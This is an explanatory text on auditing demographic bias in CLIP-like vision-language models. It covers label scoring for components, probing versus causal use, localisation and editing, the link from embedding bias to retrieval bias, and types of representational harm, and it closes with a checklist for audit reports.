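A good label fits the images that activate a component and doesn't fit the others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring labels for single units, such as neurons, sparse features and directions. A made-up feature shows why the choice of score matters. Among 1,000 photographs of people, it is active for exactly the 100 that show blonde women.

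| Label | Photographs that fit the label | Share of active photographs that fit | Share of fitting photographs that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| "woman" | 400 | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| "blonde woman" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "smiling blonde woman" | 50 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

The overlap is the number of photographs that are active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active, fit the label, or both. It is the only score here that singles out the right label.

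Researchers often check a label by looking at the images that activate the feature most strongly and judging whether they fit, as Zaigrajew et al. and An et al. did. This check estimates what share of the photographs that activate the feature fit its label. Here "woman" would get a perfect score, and the check would not show that the feature fails to activate for three-quarters of the women.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on units whose correct label they knew. In one test, they removed half of the label's positive examples at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In a separate test, they doubled the number of positive examples by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: the overlap, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall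 curve.

Many of the failures occurred because the concept was rare in the data. A poor score is therefore more likely to mislead an auditor about people over 65, who are rare in FACET, than about women.

The study leaves out attention heads because these scores need one number per image and a head outputs a vector. An auditor could get a number by taking the dot product of the head's output with "woman" minus "man", then correlate that number with the photographs' gender labels. This would test one direction in the head's output but not a label for the whole head.

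Labelling a head takes an extra step, in which a person or language model summarises TextSpan's list of texts. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) labelled five heads by hand and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. The consistency score in *Pruning the Paradox* checks whether the texts fit the summary, but not whether the summary fits the images.

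*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does look at images for individual CLIP heads, and distinguishes heads that respond to objects from heads that respond to writing. For each feature in the object heads, the most strongly activating images showed the same thing, such as mallards, and the activation came from the part of the image with the object. For features in the writing heads, the images had little in common except writing, and the activation came from the letters. These images are direct evidence of what the heads respond to, but they are selected examples. The same method could show whether a "nurse" head responds to a person, a uniform or the word on a badge.

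Better labelling methods may help. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) made neuron labels more faithful by using contrasting images as well as the images that activate each neuron. A wider vocabulary also helped.

Even an accurate label doesn't show that training produced the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can get similar explanation scores on a trained model and on one with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) instead randomised parts of the autoencoder, such as the directions of its features. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An auditor who reports well-labelled features should also report how many such features a random baseline produces.

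### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Researchers often test whether a component carries an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the component's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains why an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the attribute. The probe may rely on something correlated with the attribute, as long hair is with being a woman. Later layers may also not use the information the probe finds.

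Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information the model uses. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple pictures, then used probes to see where they could read the count. They also used activation patching, which copies vectors from one picture's run into another's. For example, they took the vector for a shape in a picture with two shapes and used it to replace the vector for the same shape in a picture with one. If the answer changed from one to two, the model was using information in that vector.

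| Vector | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying the vector change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Middle | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Final | Yes | Yes |

A probe can therefore overstate a component's role or miss it. In an audit of CLIP, a probe's score for predicting gender would not be enough to establish whether a component contributes to bias. The experiment used one model and an artificial task, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are in CLIP.

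*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers a way to separate the two kinds of information. It ranks sparse features by their importance to a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

CLIP makes part of this easier, because an auditor can calculate a head's direct contribution to a choice between two captions. A gender head might push images of women towards "nurse" and away from "doctor" but contribute nothing to the choice between "violinist" and "cellist". An audit can therefore support step 3 only for the captions the auditor tested.

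### Locating a bias and correcting it

Ablation is better evidence than a probe that a model uses a component. Research on language models shows that this claim is separate from two others: that the bias is stored in the component, and that the component is the best place to correct it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. They located each fact with causal tracing:

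1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to "The Space Needle". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Restore the original vectors at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best in the layers where restoring the vectors had the largest effect.

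The tracing results did little to predict how well an edit would work. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, but tracing never added more than about three percentage points.

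They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Tracing may still correctly show where the model carries a fact, even if it doesn't show where an edit will work.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. They used probes to choose 16 of a language model's 1,024 heads as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful than editing random heads did, which looked like good evidence for the location. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these heads, the edit was as effective as training the whole model, and none of the five had a high probe score.

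The layer at which a fact is located can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 for different phrasings. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that an audit of CLIP should repeat its tests with paraphrased captions.

Other results are more favourable to localisation. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model. But when they edited only the layers that look up a fact, the old answer was less likely to return after they rephrased the prompt as a multiple-choice question or retrained the model on some of the original facts. Understanding what a component does can therefore help researchers choose what to edit.

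*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localisation works well for factual knowledge because the MLP layers that hold it are relatively stable during further training. For other tasks, a list of the important components can become outdated as the model changes. The evidence on gender in CLIP concerns attention heads, so a developer who fine-tunes the model should repeat the audit.

These findings are less of a problem for CLIP experiments that use mean ablation, which only removes the variation in a head's output and so is less able to create a new behaviour than a trained edit is. They are more of a problem for Locate-Then-Correct's use of class information, which is more like Wang and Veitch's edits because it strengthens part of a head's output.

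Even when a head is correctly identified, editing it may be a poor way to reduce bias. Yasser and colleagues warn that neutralising a head can leave the model biased in another direction.

### From embeddings to search results

A model can use gender without producing different outcomes. If a model scores a photograph 0.05 higher for "doctor" than for "nurse", and a gender head lowers that margin to 0.03, the model still classifies the photograph as "doctor". Step 4 therefore needs evidence about the final classifications or search results.

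*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in retrieval. The researchers used two sizes of CLIP (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and BLIP-2, another model that compares images with text. They took photographs of people who had identified their own race and gender, and blended faces within each of six groups to get 1,000 images per group.

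For each face, they measured how much closer its embedding lay to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones:

d = (average similarity to 25 pleasant words − average similarity to 25 unpleasant words) / standard deviation of the similarities

They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest words from a list of about 20,000, and they averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words are. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the 1,000 faces in a group. Related experiments searched for images with text or measured how often a search returned each group.

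| What the experiment compared | Images used to search for text | Text used to search for images |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of general images and words | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Group membership of faces and group names | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Pleasantness associated with each group | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Groups associated with pleasant or unpleasant material | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 analyses but was much weaker for some groups. In BLIP-2, when group names were used to retrieve general images, it was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, compared with 0.86 for White women. The embeddings also associated Black women with the most unpleasant material, followed by Black men. They associated Asian women with the most pleasant material.

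These correlations are strong, but both measures depend on the same cosine similarities, and the 50 words in the embedding test come from the list that the model searches. We would therefore expect a face closer to "happy" than to "abusive" to retrieve more pleasant words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since it varies between groups, and they acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causation.

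The correlations also don't measure the gap between groups, because the researchers calculated them within each group. If a model made the results for every Black woman less pleasant by the same amount, the correlation for Black women would stay the same. The average scores for each group would show the difference.

The finding applies to models that developers use without further training. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier work in which bias in embeddings did not consistently predict bias after fine-tuning, and Ramos and colleagues found the same for systems built on OpenCLIP.

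These correlations also don't validate a label on a single component. They concern the whole embedding, which sums hundreds of terms, some of which may cancel what a "woman" head adds. Removing heads that had no demographic label has changed skew, and projecting out a direction made from gender words has sometimes raised it. A researcher could test individual heads directly by calculating the association score for each head's contribution, then checking whether that score predicts how the search results change when the head is ablated.

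### When a difference is a harm

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, examined systems that attach descriptive tags to images. They distinguish harms of allocation, which deprive people of opportunities or resources such as jobs and housing, from harms of representation, which affect how people see a social group. They describe four kinds of representational harm:

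- **Reifying** a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, for example by assuming that gender is always visible in a photograph.
- **Stereotyping** includes tagging female doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** a group suggests that its members deserve less respect, as when a system tags Black people as gorillas.
- **Erasing** a group includes failing to tag someone who wears a hijab as a person.

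An accurate output can also do harm. If a system tags men by profession and women by appearance, every tag may be correct, but together they suggest that a woman's looks matter more than her work. Comparing accuracy between men and women would not detect this.

The same head can be useful for one query and harmful for another. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the gender entry of a photograph's embedding if it shows a man and −0.5 if it shows a woman. If the caption "a woman repairing a car" has −0.10 in that entry, the head gives photographs of women an advantage of 0.10, as the user intended. If "a doctor" has 0.04, the head gives photographs of men an advantage of 0.04, although the user didn't mention gender.

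Removing the head eliminates both advantages. A search for a woman repairing a car would no longer rank women above men, which could make female mechanics harder to find. Requiring every component to be free of gender information would create the same problem, but correcting only the caption "a doctor" would avoid it.

Equal shares in search results are not always the right target either. If someone searches for photographs of doctors for a careers leaflet, an equal mix of men and women could avoid suggesting that medicine is a job for men. The same mix would give a historian searching a hospital's archive from the 1950s a false picture of who worked there.

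Katzman and colleagues describe a similar conflict for tags. Assigning tags equally to Black and white football players might reduce stereotyping, but it could also hide the role race plays in the players' lives. They suggest the right choice depends partly on the use. A social media company might remove a tag to avoid demeaning people, while the makers of a tool for blind users might decide that leaving people out is worse.

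If a recruiter searches profile photographs, a woman who appears too far down the list may lose the chance of an interview, which is a harm of allocation. An auditor would need to know whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of appearing near the top, even if the results contained equal shares of men and women overall.

Evidence from inside a model is not enough to identify the kind of harm. Katzman and colleagues found that researchers could use any of the main measurement approaches, including studies of internals, to investigate any of the four kinds of harm, so they recommend that researchers state which one they mean. Huang and Chang's results show why encoded gender is an unreliable sign that a system is using gender improperly, although some tests that Katzman and colleagues describe treat it as one.

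### The case for using labels anyway

Labels can help an auditor decide which components to test first, even if they don't prove any of the later steps. An auditor can ablate each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 one at a time, but there are 635,376 possible sets of four heads, and sparse autoencoders often have thousands of features.

Labels also make a hypothesis specific enough for an experiment to disprove. If a "woman" head causes the model to classify female doctors as "nurses", ablating it should move those predictions towards "doctor" more than ablating random heads does. Head L23H4 passed a test of this kind, while the age heads in the same audit had little effect. The label also helps auditors choose which side effects to check for, such as changes in the results of searches that mention women.

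*Position* (2025) makes the related argument that sparse autoencoders may be less effective than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones, including concepts that bias a model's outputs. An auditor who starts with the features could find biases that nobody had thought to list, such as ones linked to uniforms or camera angles.

This benefit is smaller if the auditor tests only the components that match chosen words such as "man" and "woman". Testing a sample of unlabelled components would help estimate how much this search misses.

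### What an audit report should state

1. **Label:** the candidate texts, the images and the similarity of the best and second-best matches. The report should also give a score that penalises labels for being too broad or too narrow, calculated on images that the auditor didn't use to choose the label.
2. **Attribute:** how well the component's output separates the groups within the same occupation or scene, how many images each group has, and whether the group labels come from the people shown, annotators or an image generator's prompts.
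3. **Use:** the exact captions, the version of the model and what replaced the component's output. Results for comparable random components belong here, as does a statement of whether the auditor chose the component on the same images.
4. **Outcome:** results for each group before and after the change, with their direction and uncertainty, and the effect on accuracy. For search, the report should give the target shares and the number of results examined.
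5. **Harm:** the intended use, the people affected, and whether the concern is representation or a lost opportunity. The report should explain why the chosen target suits that use and who might be worse off after a correction. If the auditor has no particular use in mind, the report should describe a difference between groups and not call it a harm.
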